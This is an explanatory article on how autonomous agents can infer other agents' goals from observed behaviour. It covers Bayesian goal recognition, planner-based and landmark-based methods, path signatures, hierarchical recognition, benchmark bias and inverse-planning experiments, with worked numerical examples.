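# Inferring the goals of other autonomous agents in a shared environment

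## What is goal inference, and what does an observer need for it?

Goal inference means using another agent's visible behaviour to work out what it is trying to achieve. The agent may be a person, a vehicle, a drone or a trading program. The task arises wherever agents share a space without telling each other their goals. Researchers in artificial intelligence have studied it since the 1970s, mostly under the name goal recognition.

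Suppose a car is waiting to pull out of a side road while an automated car approaches along the main road. The automated car is the observer, the agent that does the inferring. The waiting car, with its driver, is the actor. The observer might want to know the actor's next movement, such as whether it will pull out in the next two seconds. It might also want to know the actor's plan, which is to turn left, pass the lights and take the second right. The actor's goal is to reach the school, and the reason for that goal is that a child finishes lessons at three. If roadworks close the second right, the actor will change its plan but still head for the school. If the child has already gone home with a friend, the actor will drop the goal too, and only an observer that knew the reason could have predicted that.

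Different research communities focus on different items from this list. Engineers who forecast an actor's next manoeuvre or path call their work intent prediction, whether or not they identify a goal. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) separates methods that predict what an agent will do in a given situation from plan recognition, which also identifies the goal behind the actions. Pereira (2020), in *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models*, treats goal recognition as a part of plan recognition. However, these terms are used loosely, and *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning* (2019) notes that "plan recognition" has come to cover inferring goals, intentions, plans or any mixture of them. Activity recognition is a lower-level task than all of these and turns raw sensor data into labelled actions such as "creeping forward". *Goal Recognition as a Deep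 Learning Task* (2022) describes those labelled actions as a possible input to goal recognition.

Formal work mostly leaves out the reason an agent has for its goal. Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, reserved the label "End" for events that are not steps in any larger event, and his recogniser stopped there. He conceded in a footnote that the idea may be problematic in general. Collecting a child is both the reason for driving to the school and a goal that the drive serves. In practice, the observer's designer decides where this chain of means and ends stops.

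### The ingredients

Formally, a goal inference problem usually consists of a model of the environment, a starting state, a set of candidate goals and a sequence of observed actions. The task is to find which candidate goal the actions were meant to achieve. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) uses this definition, following earlier work by Ramírez and Geffner.

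A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment, for example that the car is at the line, its indicator is on and the road to the right is clear. An action changes the state. It has preconditions, which must hold before the actor can take it, and effects, which hold afterwards. It also has a cost, such as time, fuel or risk, which many planning researchers set to 1 for every action. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a state in which the goal holds, and it is optimal if no other plan has a lower cost. A policy gives the action to take, or the probability of each action, in every state the actor might be in. Policies suit traffic better than plans because other drivers rarely behave exactly as a plan assumes.

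Pereira and colleagues illustrate the problem with lettered blocks on a table. The actor will build a stack that spells RED, BED or SAD from top to bottom, and the observer does not know which. The actor takes D off B and puts it down, takes E off A and stacks it on D, picks up R, and stacks R on E. The goal is easy to infer from the whole sequence but much harder without the last action, because stacking E on D is a step towards BED as well as RED. Real observations often have such gaps, and they may also contain noise, such as a sensor report of an action that never happened.

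Two more ingredients turn this into a problem of probability. The prior is the probability the observer gives each candidate goal before it sees any behaviour. The likelihood is the probability of the observed behaviour if the actor had a particular goal. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probability of each goal once the observer has taken the behaviour into account:

P(goal | observations) = P(observations | goal) × P(goal) / P(observations)

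The denominator is the sum of the numerator over all the candidate goals. Dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

An observer might at first think the waiting car is equally likely to be going to the school or the motorway. It then sees the driver indicate left, edge to the left of the lane and turn the front wheels left. Each step has a probability of 0.8 if the driver is going to the school and 0.3 if going to the motorway. If the steps are independent given the goal, the likelihoods are 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 for the school and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 for the motorway. The priors are equal and cancel, so the posterior for the school is 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.027), or about 0.95, up from 0.73 after the first step and 0.88 after the second.

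The result depends on both assumptions. If the observer had initially given the school a one-in-ten chance, the same three steps would have brought the probability to 0.68. Treating the steps as independent also overstates the evidence, since a driver who has indicated left will nearly always turn the wheels left. If the second and third steps follow automatically from the first, they add no evidence, and the correct probability is still 0.73.

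The hard part is the likelihood, which is the probability of each action under each goal. Bayes' rule uses this probability but doesn't provide a way to calculate it. An observer can estimate it with a planning algorithm, which compares how efficiently different routes reach the goal, or with a model trained on recorded behaviour. Much of the difference between methods is in how they estimate the likelihood.

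### Whether the actor knows, and when the observer must decide

The likelihood also depends on the actor's attitude to the observer. In keyhole recognition, the actor does not know or care that somebody is watching. In intended recognition, the actor arranges its behaviour to make its purpose clear. Kautz credits both terms to Cohen, Perrault and Allen (1981). Conversation is the standard case of intended recognition. Blaylock (2001), in *Retroactive Recognition of Interleaved Plans for Natural Language Dialogue*, gives the example of someone asking a robot whether it has a watch. The speaker may want to know the time, settle an argument about what sort of watches robots wear, or find parts to escape from a burning room. Each purpose calls for a different answer, and the speaker relies on the listener to choose the right one.

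In adversarial recognition, the actor tries to hide or disguise its goal. Blaylock mentioned this third kind in a footnote, remarking that it had received very little research. Geib and Goldman (2001), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents*, studied it for intruders in computer networks, where the observer can no longer assume that it sees every action and must infer some from traces such as deleted log files.

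Most methods are built for the keyhole case and assume that the actor's behaviour does not depend on the observer's presence. The 2017 survey said this of the "vast majority" of methods at the time, and the assumption is still common. Anschel and Keren (2026) state it explicitly in *WoRD*, a method for inferring the destinations of moving agents. The assumption is reasonable for someone watching a junction from a window, but harder to justify for two cars that meet at one, because the waiting driver is reacting to the approaching car and may be inching forward partly to be noticed.

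An investigator with a complete record can use late actions to make sense of early ones, but an observer that shares the road has to form a belief after every new observation, without seeing what comes next. Anschel and Keren tested their method on recordings of vehicles at roundabouts, where cars bound for different exits follow the same arc for most of the way and can be told apart only by the exit manoeuvre. While a car is on the shared arc, the observer should spread its belief over several exits. Settling on one is a mistake even if it turns out to be right, because nothing the observer had seen justified that confidence.

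### From plan libraries to models of the environment

Early research on goal inference drew partly on psychology. *The plan recognition problem* (Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson, 1978) presented a system named BELIEVER as a theory of how people understand the actions of others. In the experiments behind it, which Blaylock describes, subjects read a description of a sequence of actions and stopped at intervals to summarise what they thought the person was trying to do. They tended to commit to a single explanation even when the evidence was quite ambiguous. When they lacked details they kept the explanation vague ("John is getting something to eat"), and when a later action contradicted it they replaced it with another. BELIEVER imitated this by matching each action against one expected plan and revising that plan when the match failed, though its designers never specified how it should choose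 between possible revisions. Blaylock points out that most later systems instead keep many hypotheses and rule some out as evidence comes in.

Kautz and Allen set the pattern for that later work in 1986. In Geib and Goldman's summary, Kautz and Allen defined plan recognition as finding a smallest set of top-level actions that would explain everything observed. Their recogniser used a library of known plans and their steps. Kautz's 1991 chapter gives a small example with four top-level activities: hiking, hunting, robbing a bank and cashing a cheque. Hunting involves getting a gun and going to the woods, while robbing a bank involves getting a gun and going to the bank. If the observer sees someone get a gun, it can conclude that the person is hunting or robbing a bank, but only by assuming that the library is complete and that getting a gun is never a step in anything else. If the person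 then goes to a bank, the observer concludes that a robbery is under way, because one plan is a simpler explanation than two.

The person might instead be cashing a cheque on the way to a hunting trip. Kautz knew this, and his system would reach that conclusion if told that no robbery was taking place. But it could not take into account that robbers are rarer than hunters who need cash. Charniak and Goldman argued in 1993 that plan recognition should be Bayesian, largely for this reason. A prior lets the observer prefer a more complicated explanation when the simple one is improbable to begin with.

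A second weakness, which priors did not fix, is that a library contains only the plans that somebody wrote into it. Kautz said his approach suited stereotypical behaviour in domains where the designer can list every way of achieving a goal in advance. *Assimilation in Plan Recognition via Truth Maintenance with Reduced Redundancy*, a thesis on repairing this fault, states: "Faced with a novel plan, these systems simply fail." For example, a driver might reach the school through a supermarket car park to avoid the lights, but a library is unlikely to list that route. Writing the library is also slow and requires considerable expert knowledge, as Pereira notes. The main alternative is to describe the actions available in the environment and let an algorithm work out which plans they allow. The car park route then needs no entry of its own, provided the map shows that a car can drive through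 the car park.

### When the true goal is not on the list

An observer with a model of the environment still needs a list of possible goals, even though it no longer needs a list of plans. The definition used by Pereira and colleagues requires the true goal to be among the candidates, and *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the requirement. *GRAIL* (2026), which presents a method that learns from examples of goal-directed behaviour, describes a closed and known set of goals as the standard formulation in much of the field.

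The posterior does not show when this requirement fails. In the school and motorway example, suppose the driver is in fact going somewhere else, so that each of the three steps has a probability of only 0.08 under the school goal and 0.03 under the motorway goal. Both goals now explain the behaviour badly, with likelihoods a thousand times smaller than before, but the ratio between them is unchanged, so the posterior for the school is again 0.95. The low overall probability of the observations, the denominator in Bayes' rule, would indicate the problem, but dividing by it makes the two posteriors sum to one however small the likelihoods are.

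Anschel and Keren tested this case in simulation. An agent moved around an obstacle towards one of two goals in a space ten metres square. The experimenters replaced the true goal in the candidate list with two others well off the agent's path, so every candidate was wrong. Over 200 runs, they recorded the probability that each of four observers gave its top candidate at the end. A recogniser built on hand-specified reference paths gave 1.00 every time. A crude rule based on distance and heading averaged 0.98, and a particle filter, which tracks many weighted guesses at once, averaged 0.82. Anschel and Keren's own method, WoRD, had the lowest average, 0.80, and reached 0.9 in only 3% of runs, against 38% for the particle filter. They describe WoRD as degrading towards uncertainty. That seems too generous, because a completely uncertain observer would have given each of the three candidates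 0.33.

A longer list is the obvious remedy, but it can reduce accuracy. When Anschel and Keren kept the true goal and added six irrelevant candidates, WoRD's accuracy fell from 93% to 75%. *GRAML* (2025) addresses a related difficulty, that the set of goals changes from one problem to the next, by learning a measure of similarity between sequences of behaviour. It can adapt quickly to a new goal once somebody supplies it, but it still returns the closest goal it has, even if that goal is a poor match.

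An observer can also add a candidate that means "something else", but it is hard to say how probable an action would be under an unspecified goal. A crude solution is to treat every available action as equally likely. With four possible actions at each step, the likelihood of three steps under "something else" is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.016. If all three candidates start out equally probable, "something else" takes 97% of the posterior in the case where the school and the motorway both fit badly. The extra candidate doesn't help if the driver is heading to a petrol station on the same street as the school. The first three steps then fit the school well, so the observer will still believe the driver is going to the school, at odds of better than ten to one.

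## How can a planning algorithm work out an agent's goal?

A planning algorithm, or planner, takes a starting state, a set of available actions and a goal, and searches for an efficient sequence of actions that reaches the goal. For each candidate goal, an observer can run a planner from the actor's position to work out what an actor with that goal would sensibly do, then compare this with what the actor did. The comparison gives the likelihood used in Bayes' rule, without requiring a library of plans or recordings of past behaviour. The method depends on the rationality assumption, that an actor tends to choose more efficient ways of reaching its goal.

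### From a strict test to a probability

*Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) starts with a strict test, which a candidate goal passes only if at least one optimal plan for it contains the observed actions in the observed order. Other actions may come in between, so the test still works when some actions go unobserved. In one example, someone is stacking lettered blocks to spell YEAR, YEAST or TRAY. Each word takes at least 14 actions. If the plan must also include the observed actions, YEAR and YEAST take more than 14 but TRAY still takes 14, so TRAY is the only goal left.

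The test has no room for a wasted step. One detour eliminates the true goal, and if the actor's route is inefficient for every candidate, the observer is left with no goals at all. The following year Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced the test with a probability. For each candidate goal G and observations O, the planner now finds two costs:

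- c(G, O), the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches G and includes the observations
- c(G, not O), the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches G and does not include them all in order

Ordinary planners cannot take observations into account, so Ramírez and Geffner write them into the description of the environment. They give each observed action an extra effect that switches on a marker if the previous observed action's marker is already on. The last marker can then be on only if all the observed actions have happened in the right order. Adding "last marker on" to the goal makes the planner look for a plan that fits the observations, and adding "last marker off" makes it look for one that does not.

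The observer then takes the difference between the two costs:

Δ(G) = c(G, O) − c(G, not O)

The model makes the probability of each kind of behaviour fall exponentially with its cost:

P(O | G) = α × exp(−β × c(G, O))

P(not O | G) = α × exp(−β × c(G, not O))

Here α is whatever number makes the two probabilities add up to one, and beta (β) is the rationality parameter, which says how strongly the actor prefers cheaper plans. Solving for the likelihood gives:

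P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × Δ(G)))

If fitting the observations adds no cost to the actor's plan, Δ is zero and the likelihood is 0.5. If fitting them takes the actor out of its way, Δ is positive and the likelihood is lower. If avoiding them would have meant a detour, Δ is negative and the likelihood is above 0.5. When beta is near zero, the actor hardly cares about cost, and every likelihood is close to 0.5. The formula uses a difference because reaching a distant goal always takes a higher-cost plan, and distance alone is not evidence against a goal.

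Ramírez and Geffner illustrate the formula with a problem they call Noisy Walk. An actor starts in the middle of the bottom row of an 11-by-11 grid and heads for one of six cells, labelled A to F. Horizontal and vertical moves cost 1, and diagonal moves cost √2. The actor is going to E, but its route is so roundabout that it doesn't fit an optimal plan for any of the six goals, so the 2009 test would reject them all.

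After six steps, the shortest path to A that includes the observed moves has length 7 + 3√2, or about 11.24. The shortest path that does not include them has length 1 + 5√2, or about 8.07. The difference is 3.17, so with beta at 1 the likelihood for A is 1 / (1 + e^3.17), or 0.04. For C, the difference is 2(√2 − 1), or 0.83, which gives a likelihood of 0.30. With equal priors, C is between seven and eight times as probable as A. Halving beta would raise the likelihoods to 0.17 for A and 0.40 for C, making C a little over twice as probable.

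The actor is not going to either cell. A, B and C are the most probable goals until step 3, C and D are the most probable after step 7, and E alone is the most probable only after step 11. The observer is wrong for most of the walk, though its beliefs are reasonable given what it has seen.

### What the formula leaves out

The correct likelihood would add together the probabilities of all the plans for G that contain the observations. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge that theirs considers only the lowest-cost plan that contains the observations and the lowest-cost plan that doesn't. Suppose four plans for a goal tie for the lowest cost, and only one of them contains the observations. The likelihood should be one in four, but the formula gives one in two because the two plans it compares have the same cost.

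They defend the approximation for cases where low-cost plans are much more probable than high-cost ones and no other plan on either side comes close to the best one. But grids and street networks often have many equally short routes. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, draw a map on which one goal has two shortest routes from the start and another has 3,003. If an agent sets off in a direction that suits both goals, that direction is much stronger evidence for the first, but the formula gives both the same likelihood.

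The method also assumes that each action has a predictable effect, that the actor and observer both know the full starting state, and that the observed actions took place. It assumes, too, that the actor and observer judge plans by the same criteria. A driver who avoids a junction because she dislikes it will look irrational to an observer that judges routes only by travel time.

### Accuracy and running time

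Ramírez and Geffner tested the method in six domains. In Block Words, the actor spells one of 20 words with six blocks. In Easy IPC Grid, it carries keys around a grid with locked cells, and in Logistics, it moves packages by truck and plane. In Intrusion Detection, a hacker attacks servers. In Campus, the observer infers a student's activity from changes in location, and in Kitchen, which meal someone is making. The table gives results with half of the actor's actions observed, averaged over 15 problems per domain. The optimal planner guarantees a lowest-cost plan, while the greedy planner stops at the first plan it finds.

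| Domain | Candidate goals (average) | Optimal planner: time | Optimal planner: true goal ranked top or joint top | Greedy planner: time | Greedy planner: true goal ranked top or joint top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block Words | 20 | 1,423 s | 100% | 53 s | 54% |
| Easy IPC Grid | 7.5 | 203 s | 100% | 9.2 s | 100% |
| Intrusion Detection | 15 | 104 s | 100% | 4.4 s | 100% |
| Logistics | 10 | 813 s | 100% | 5.4 s | 100% |
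| Campus | 2 | 1.1 s | 100% | 0.8 s | 80% |
| Kitchen | 3 | 219 s | 100% | 0.7 s | 100% |

With only a tenth of the actions observed, the optimal planner still ranked the true goal first or tied for first in at least 75% of problems in every domain, though in Block Words an average of six words tied for first. The greedy planner was nearly as good in most domains, but in Block Words it never ranked the true word first with a tenth of the actions observed, so Ramírez and Geffner's description of it as not far behind in quality doesn't hold there. A greedy planner overestimates some costs more than others, which distorts the difference between them.

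These scores come from favourable conditions, since the simulated actor in four of the domains followed an optimal plan, as the method expects. The running times are a more obvious problem. The optimal planner needed almost 24 minutes for a Block Words problem, and an observer that updates its beliefs as it watches has to run the planner twice per goal after every new action. Computers are faster now, but the observer would still need the same number of runs.

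### A shortcut for paths

Masters and Sardina derived, in two steps, a method that takes much less computation for actors that are only travelling from one place to another.

The first step replaces c(G, not O) with the cost of the cheapest route to G, whatever it passes through. The two costs differ only when every optimal route to G passes through all the observed points. Otherwise, at least one optimal route misses an observed point, so the cheapest route that doesn't contain all the observations is itself optimal. This is always the case when the actor has already gone out of its way. Masters and Sardina's shorter *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for the Path-Planning Domain* (2018) gives the example of someone at the front gate of a house that also has a back door. Under the original formula, being at the gate is positive evidence for the house, because avoiding the gate would mean going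 round the back. The simpler formula gives a difference of zero.

The exception is common on railways. Suppose a passenger boards a Circle Line train at Edgware Road in London and is still on it at Great Portland Street. King's Cross, Moorgate and Liverpool Street all lie further along the line, and the simpler formula ranks them equally. The original ranks King's Cross first, because travelling the other way round would have added the most stops to a journey there. Masters and Sardina doubt that this is a useful conclusion. The ranking does follow from Bayes' rule, but it hardly matters at a beta of 1 per stop, because the other way round is so much longer for all three stations that their likelihoods are all close to one.

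The second step splits the cost of a route through the observations into the part up to the actor's present position and the part from there to the goal. The first part is the same for every candidate goal, so it cancels out when the observer compares them. That leaves:

cost(present position to G) − cost(start to G)

If the priors are equal, the goal with the lowest value is the most probable. The route the agent took to its current position doesn't affect the ranking. A passenger in an airport may criss-cross the terminal to buy a paper and get coffee, but an observer can rank the gates knowing only which entrance the passenger used and where the passenger is now. The observer can also calculate the ranking for every point in the terminal before anyone arrives.

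The same reasoning gives a radius around each goal within which that goal is always the most probable. With two goals, the radius for the first is half of (distance between the goals + distance from start to first goal − distance from start to second goal). If two gates are 9 units apart and lie 11 and 8 units from the entrance, the radius is 6 for the further gate and 3 for the nearer one. A guard watching the further gate can ignore everyone more than 6 units away from it, but will miss some people who are already heading there.

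On large game maps of open landscape, the original formula took between 17 and 56 seconds per problem on average, depending on how much of the path the observer saw and how direct the path was. The shortcut took less than two seconds and always gave the same most probable goal as the original formula. On maps made of connected rooms, the original formula often exceeded a three-minute limit.

The shortcut works only if the actor's position captures everything relevant about its situation. A car's position, for example, does not show how much fuel is in the tank. A car that sets off with 10 litres of petrol can reach a goal that needs 8 litres without refuelling, but has to stop at a petrol station on the way to one that needs 12. The shortcut also ignores the actor's style of travel. Masters and Sardina imagine a traveller from Melbourne who is bound for either Sydney or Adelaide. An observer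 sees the traveller at Lakes Entrance, on the coast to the east, and the shortcut correctly favours Sydney. But an observer who then assumed the quickest road would predict an inland town such as Bombala as the next stop, when a traveller who has chosen the scenic route is more likely to carry on along the coast to Eden. An observer that has to avoid a collision needs to predict the next movement at least as much as the destination.

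### How confident should the observer be?

A method can rank goals correctly and still assign them badly wrong probabilities. Suppose an actor starts 10 units from each of two goals and is now 6 units from one and 12 from the other. The shortcut gives values of −4 and +2, a difference of 6. If the likelihood is proportional to exp(−β × value), the odds in favour of the nearer goal are e^6, or about 400 to 1, when β is 1. The same movement gives odds of e^3, or about 20 to 1, when β is 0.5.

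The choice of beta can determine which goal the observer finds more likely. If the observer had started with odds of 100 to 1 against the nearer goal, a beta of 1 would leave it favouring that goal by 4 to 1, while a beta of 0.5 would leave it favouring the other by 5 to 1. A value of beta is meaningful only if the unit of cost is specified. If the observer started with even odds and measured the same journey in units half as long, the values would be 12 apart, and a beta of 1 would give odds of more than 160,000 to 1.

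The result also depends on the exact form of the likelihood. Putting −4 and +2 into Ramírez and Geffner's formula, 1 / (1 + exp(β × Δ)), gives odds of only about 8 to 1 at a beta of 1, because the formula flattens out when differences are negative. Masters and Sardina saw this effect in their tests. Where the shortcut and the original formula gave the true goal different probabilities, the average gap was between 0.14 and 0.49, depending on the type of problem. Adding 800 to every value to keep them all positive cut the average gap to about 0.05 or less. In the two-goal example, the same correction brings the odds back to about 400 to 1.

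Masters and Sardina also report that a beta of 1 tended to produce probabilities of 1 or 0, while 0.01 made all the goals almost equally probable. They used 0.1, which avoids both extremes but is not an estimate of how closely real travellers keep to the shortest route. An observer that will act on its probabilities should fit beta to recorded behaviour, then check that goals given a 90% probability are correct about 90% of the time. Otherwise an extreme probability may reflect the designer's choice of beta more than the actor's behaviour.

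### Continuous movement

Vehicles and aircraft move through continuous space rather than from cell to cell. There, the best path that doesn't include the observations is no longer a useful comparison, because it can miss an observed point by a millimetre and be almost as good as a path that passes through it. One family of methods, known as mirroring, therefore compares the best path through the observations with the best path overall, and plans again after each new observation. In *Online Goal Recognition using Path Signature and Dynamic Time Warping*, Tesch, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) found that on maps from the game StarCraft, mirroring called the planner 49 times per problem and took an average of about 12,000 seconds, or more than three hours.

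One method does the planning in advance. For each goal, it generates several reasonably efficient paths from the start and converts them into path signatures, which are fixed-length lists of numbers that summarise each path's shape. The first numbers record how far the path has moved in each direction, and later ones record how movements in different directions combined, so going east then north gives a different signature from going north then east. The method stores the signatures in a tree, merging paths that are nearly the same. When the actor moves, the observer computes the signature of the path so far and looks for the closest stored match.

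After about five and a half minutes of preparation, this method took 0.03 seconds per problem and chose the correct goal 50.7% of the time, against 47.9% for the previous best method and 38.7% for mirroring. These figures are averages over observations of between one seventh and six sevenths of the path, so they include many early guesses. Adding dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses two paths in time to align them, raised accuracy to 53.6% but took 20.5 seconds per problem. Only the faster version would be useful for a car approaching a junction. The matching does not rely on the actor behaving optimally, as Tesch and colleagues say, but the stored paths are approximately optimal, so an actor that takes a strange route will still match them poorly.

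### Counting landmarks

Another way to save time is to use landmarks instead of planning. A landmark is a fact or action that every plan for a goal must pass through. If a town has only one bridge and the school is on the far side, crossing the bridge is a landmark for reaching the school. Pereira and colleagues find the landmarks for each candidate goal and count how many the actor has achieved.

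An algorithm can find landmarks, the facts that must be true at some point in every plan that reaches a goal, by working backwards from the goal. If all the actions that could produce a required fact share a precondition, that precondition may be a landmark. To check, the algorithm removes every action that could bring the precondition about and tests whether the goal is still reachable in a simplified version of the problem, in which actions never undo anything. If the goal is unreachable, the precondition is a landmark. Finding every landmark is as hard as planning, so the algorithm finds only some of them, and it needs to do this only once per problem.

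In their example with the words RED, BED and SAD, suppose the observer sees the actor take E off A and stack it on D. RED has then achieved 6 of its 10 landmarks, BED 5 of 10 and SAD 5 of 11. RED has the highest percentage, but it leads BED by only one landmark, and three of its six were already true before the actor moved anything. Because the lead can be this narrow, the observer can keep every goal whose percentage is within a chosen margin of the highest. A margin of ten percentage points would keep BED as a candidate. A second version of the method gives more weight to landmarks that few of the candidate goals share, since a landmark common to all of them doesn't help tell them apart.

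Landmark counting works well even when some observations are missing. If a package must pass through A, B and C in that order, an observer who sees it at C can count A and B as reached too. The method can also rule out a goal when the agent destroys something the goal requires and no action can restore it. But the share of landmarks reached measures progress toward a goal, so 60% does not mean a 0.6 probability that the agent is pursuing it, and the method does not use priors. It also has few landmarks to count when the agent can choose among many routes, because few points lie on all of them.

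Counting landmarks is much faster than mirroring. In tests by Tesch and colleagues on standard planning problems, a recogniser that counted landmarks took 0.57 seconds on average and made no calls to a planner while observing, while mirroring took 80 seconds and about 125 calls. Landmark counting had slightly lower precision, with 44.8% of the goals it returned being correct, compared with 47.3% for mirroring. A recogniser that used landmarks alongside mirroring reached 48.2% in 12.5 seconds.

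### Goals made of smaller tasks

The methods described so far treat a plan as a flat list of actions, but people often organise what they do into tasks and subtasks. Making soup includes preparing an onion, which includes picking it up and chopping it. Hierarchical planners use descriptions like this, which give one or more ways to break down each task. The earlier goal recogniser for hierarchical tasks could determine only whether a goal was compatible with the observations. It returned the goal with the lowest-cost compatible plan, so it favoured goals that have low-cost plans regardless of the observations.

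In *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*, Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026) assign probabilities to such goals. They model the actor as choosing how to break the task down, favouring lower-cost breakdowns, and then choosing an order for the steps. The model also allows for the observer not knowing how much of the plan the actor has completed. To calculate the likelihood, they compare the most probable way of doing the task that fits the observations with the most probable way overall, much as Ramírez and Geffner compare two costs.

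One test of the new method used a kitchen problem with more than 1,000 possible combinations of starter, main course and dessert. When the observer had seen every action in the first 40% of the plan, the new method identified the correct meal 44.0% of the time, against 32.6% for the earlier recogniser. At 80% of the plan, the new method was right 80.3% of the time and the earlier one 91.5%. With some actions missing, the new method's early advantage almost disappeared. The two methods were level at 40% of the plan, and the new one was 20 percentage points behind at 80%. However, by the 60% mark, the new method's three most probable meals included the correct one in more than 90% of cases, even with actions missing. It is therefore better suited to an observer that can prepare for several possibilities than to one that must pick a single goal late in the plan.

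In principle, the framework can also tolerate irrelevant actions. If an agent picked up a plate while making soup, the earlier recogniser would have ruled out soup as the goal. Tolerating such actions requires a planner that can insert extra actions into a hierarchical plan, and Zhang and colleagues note that existing planners of that kind work only under restrictions.

### Test sets built by planners

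Most research on goal recognition, including recent work with language models, uses test problems from Ramírez and Geffner or larger sets derived from theirs, in which a planner generated the actor's behaviour. Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* that this favours recognisers that have the same biases as the planner. When several plans for a goal are equally good, a planner's search procedure tends to produce certain ones, and a recogniser may do well on those but poorly on the others.

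To test this, they used a planner to generate five plans for the same goal in each problem. They removed some of the actions from each plan and gave the remaining actions to the landmark recogniser. In one blocks problem with half of the actions removed, the recogniser identified the goal from only one of the five plans.

Across the whole set, precision with a tenth of the actions observed was 57% when the recogniser had to get at least one of the five versions right, and 13% when it had to get all five. These figures rose to 90% and 54% with half of the actions observed, and to 95% and 93% with all of them observed.

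Much of that drop would happen even without planner bias. A recogniser that was right 80% of the time on each version, independently, would get all five right only about a third of the time. A cleaner test would score single plans from the old and new sets in the same way, and would include more than one recogniser. Abdelwahed and colleagues do show that a recogniser's answer can depend on which of several good plans the actor follows, especially when the observer sees little of the plan. A score based on one plan per goal can't show this. Their new problems vary the plan but not the kind of actor, since the planner that generates the plans still looks for the most efficient ones it can find.

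## What if the other agent errs or holds false beliefs?

Real actors take wrong turnings, change their minds and act on out-of-date information. Suppose a woman walking down a street stops, turns round and runs the other way. Perhaps she is moving erratically, has changed her mind about where to go, or has just posted a letter and is hurrying to her next errand. A planner-based observer can lower beta to allow for inefficient behaviour, but that treats all three explanations as the same random noise. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) uses this example to introduce a method that can compare these explanations.

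### Inverse planning

Inverse planning means working backwards from an actor's behaviour to the goal that would make it reasonable. The observer starts with a model of how the actor chooses each step. For a given goal, every available action has a value, which is higher when the action leaves the actor with a lower total cost of reaching the goal. The actor usually takes the action with the highest value but sometimes takes a worse one:

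P(action | state, goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the observer scales the results so that the probabilities of all available actions add up to one. Suppose an actor has three possible moves, which lead to total costs of 10, 11 and 12. When beta is 1, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. When beta is 2, they are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

Multiplying the probabilities of the observed steps gives the likelihood for Bayes' rule. This model gives each step its own probability, whereas Ramírez and Geffner's formula compares two whole plans. In this model, an actor that takes a wrong step plans again from where it ends up.

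Baker and colleagues compared three versions of the model, which differ in the goals they allow. In the fixed-goal version, the actor pursues one goal throughout, so any detour must be noise. In the changing-goal version, the actor may switch goals after any action, with probability gamma. In the subgoal version, the actor may visit an intermediate point on the way to its final goal. They also tested a simple rule that uses only the latest movement and selects the goal it points towards.

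In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through a maze containing three labelled goals. The experimenters told them that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of the goals. Each of the 99 clips stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. In the second experiment, participants saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four complete paths and predicted which of two routes the alien would take from a new starting point. The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings, where 1 is perfect.

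| Model | Judging the goal during the path | Judging an earlier goal afterwards | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The simple rule did nearly as well as the best model in the first experiment because most paths pointed to one goal. It failed in mazes where the wall had a gap. If the alien walked round the wall instead of going through the gap, people rated goal A almost twice as likely as goal B, since an alien heading for B would have taken the short cut. The simple rule could not distinguish the goals because the latest movement fitted both equally well. When the next step pointed clearly towards B, people switched to B, while the fixed-goal model still gave A the higher probability.

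The third experiment reversed the ranking. People inferred a subgoal when the alien went well out of its way, and they became more confident when it passed through the same point from several starting places. The changing-goal model treats each such detour as a change of goal, so it predicts further arbitrary changes.

These results show that the models agree with people, not that they identify goals correctly. People might share a mistake, and a model that matched them would make it too. Averaging their ratings can also hide disagreement. In the experiments behind BELIEVER, people tended to commit to one explanation, and if different participants commit to different goals, their average rating can look like a graded probability.

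The fitted parameters should also be reused with care. In the first experiment, the best value of gamma, the probability that an actor changes its goal after each step, was 0.25, which Baker and colleagues describe as relatively low. Taken literally, this value means an actor would keep the same goal for ten steps only about 6% of the time. That may suit short clips of aliens, but an observer watching traffic should estimate the rate from traffic data.

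### Helping and hindering

An actor's goal can also concern what somebody else is trying to do. A driver might slow down to let a waiting car pull out, or speed up to stop it. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, extended inverse planning to goals of this kind. They described the helper or hinderer's reward, the quantity it tries to maximise, as:

reward = ρ × (other agent's expected reward) − cost of own action

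If ρ is positive, the agent gains when the other does well, so it helps. If ρ is negative, it hinders. The observer can infer both agents' goals together, so it does not have to know what the other agent wants.

To test the model, 20 adults watched a large agent and a small agent move around a maze containing a flower and a tree. The small agent wanted to reach one of these objects. The large agent might also want an object, or it might want to help or hinder the small agent. It could push the small agent and, in half of the 24 scenarios, it could also push a boulder. Participants judged the agents' goals at four points in each scenario.

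The alternative to inverse planning was a model that used ten visual cues, such as the distance between the agents, with weights fitted to people's answers. Overall, the two models performed similarly, with correlations of 0.83 for inverse planning and 0.77 for the cue model, but inverse planning did much better when the task was to tell helping from hindering (0.73 versus 0.44). The cue model also transferred badly, with a correlation of only 0.42 on scenarios with a boulder after training on scenarios without one. Moving a boulder out of an agent's way looks quite different from pushing the agent towards a flower, but both increase that agent's expected reward.

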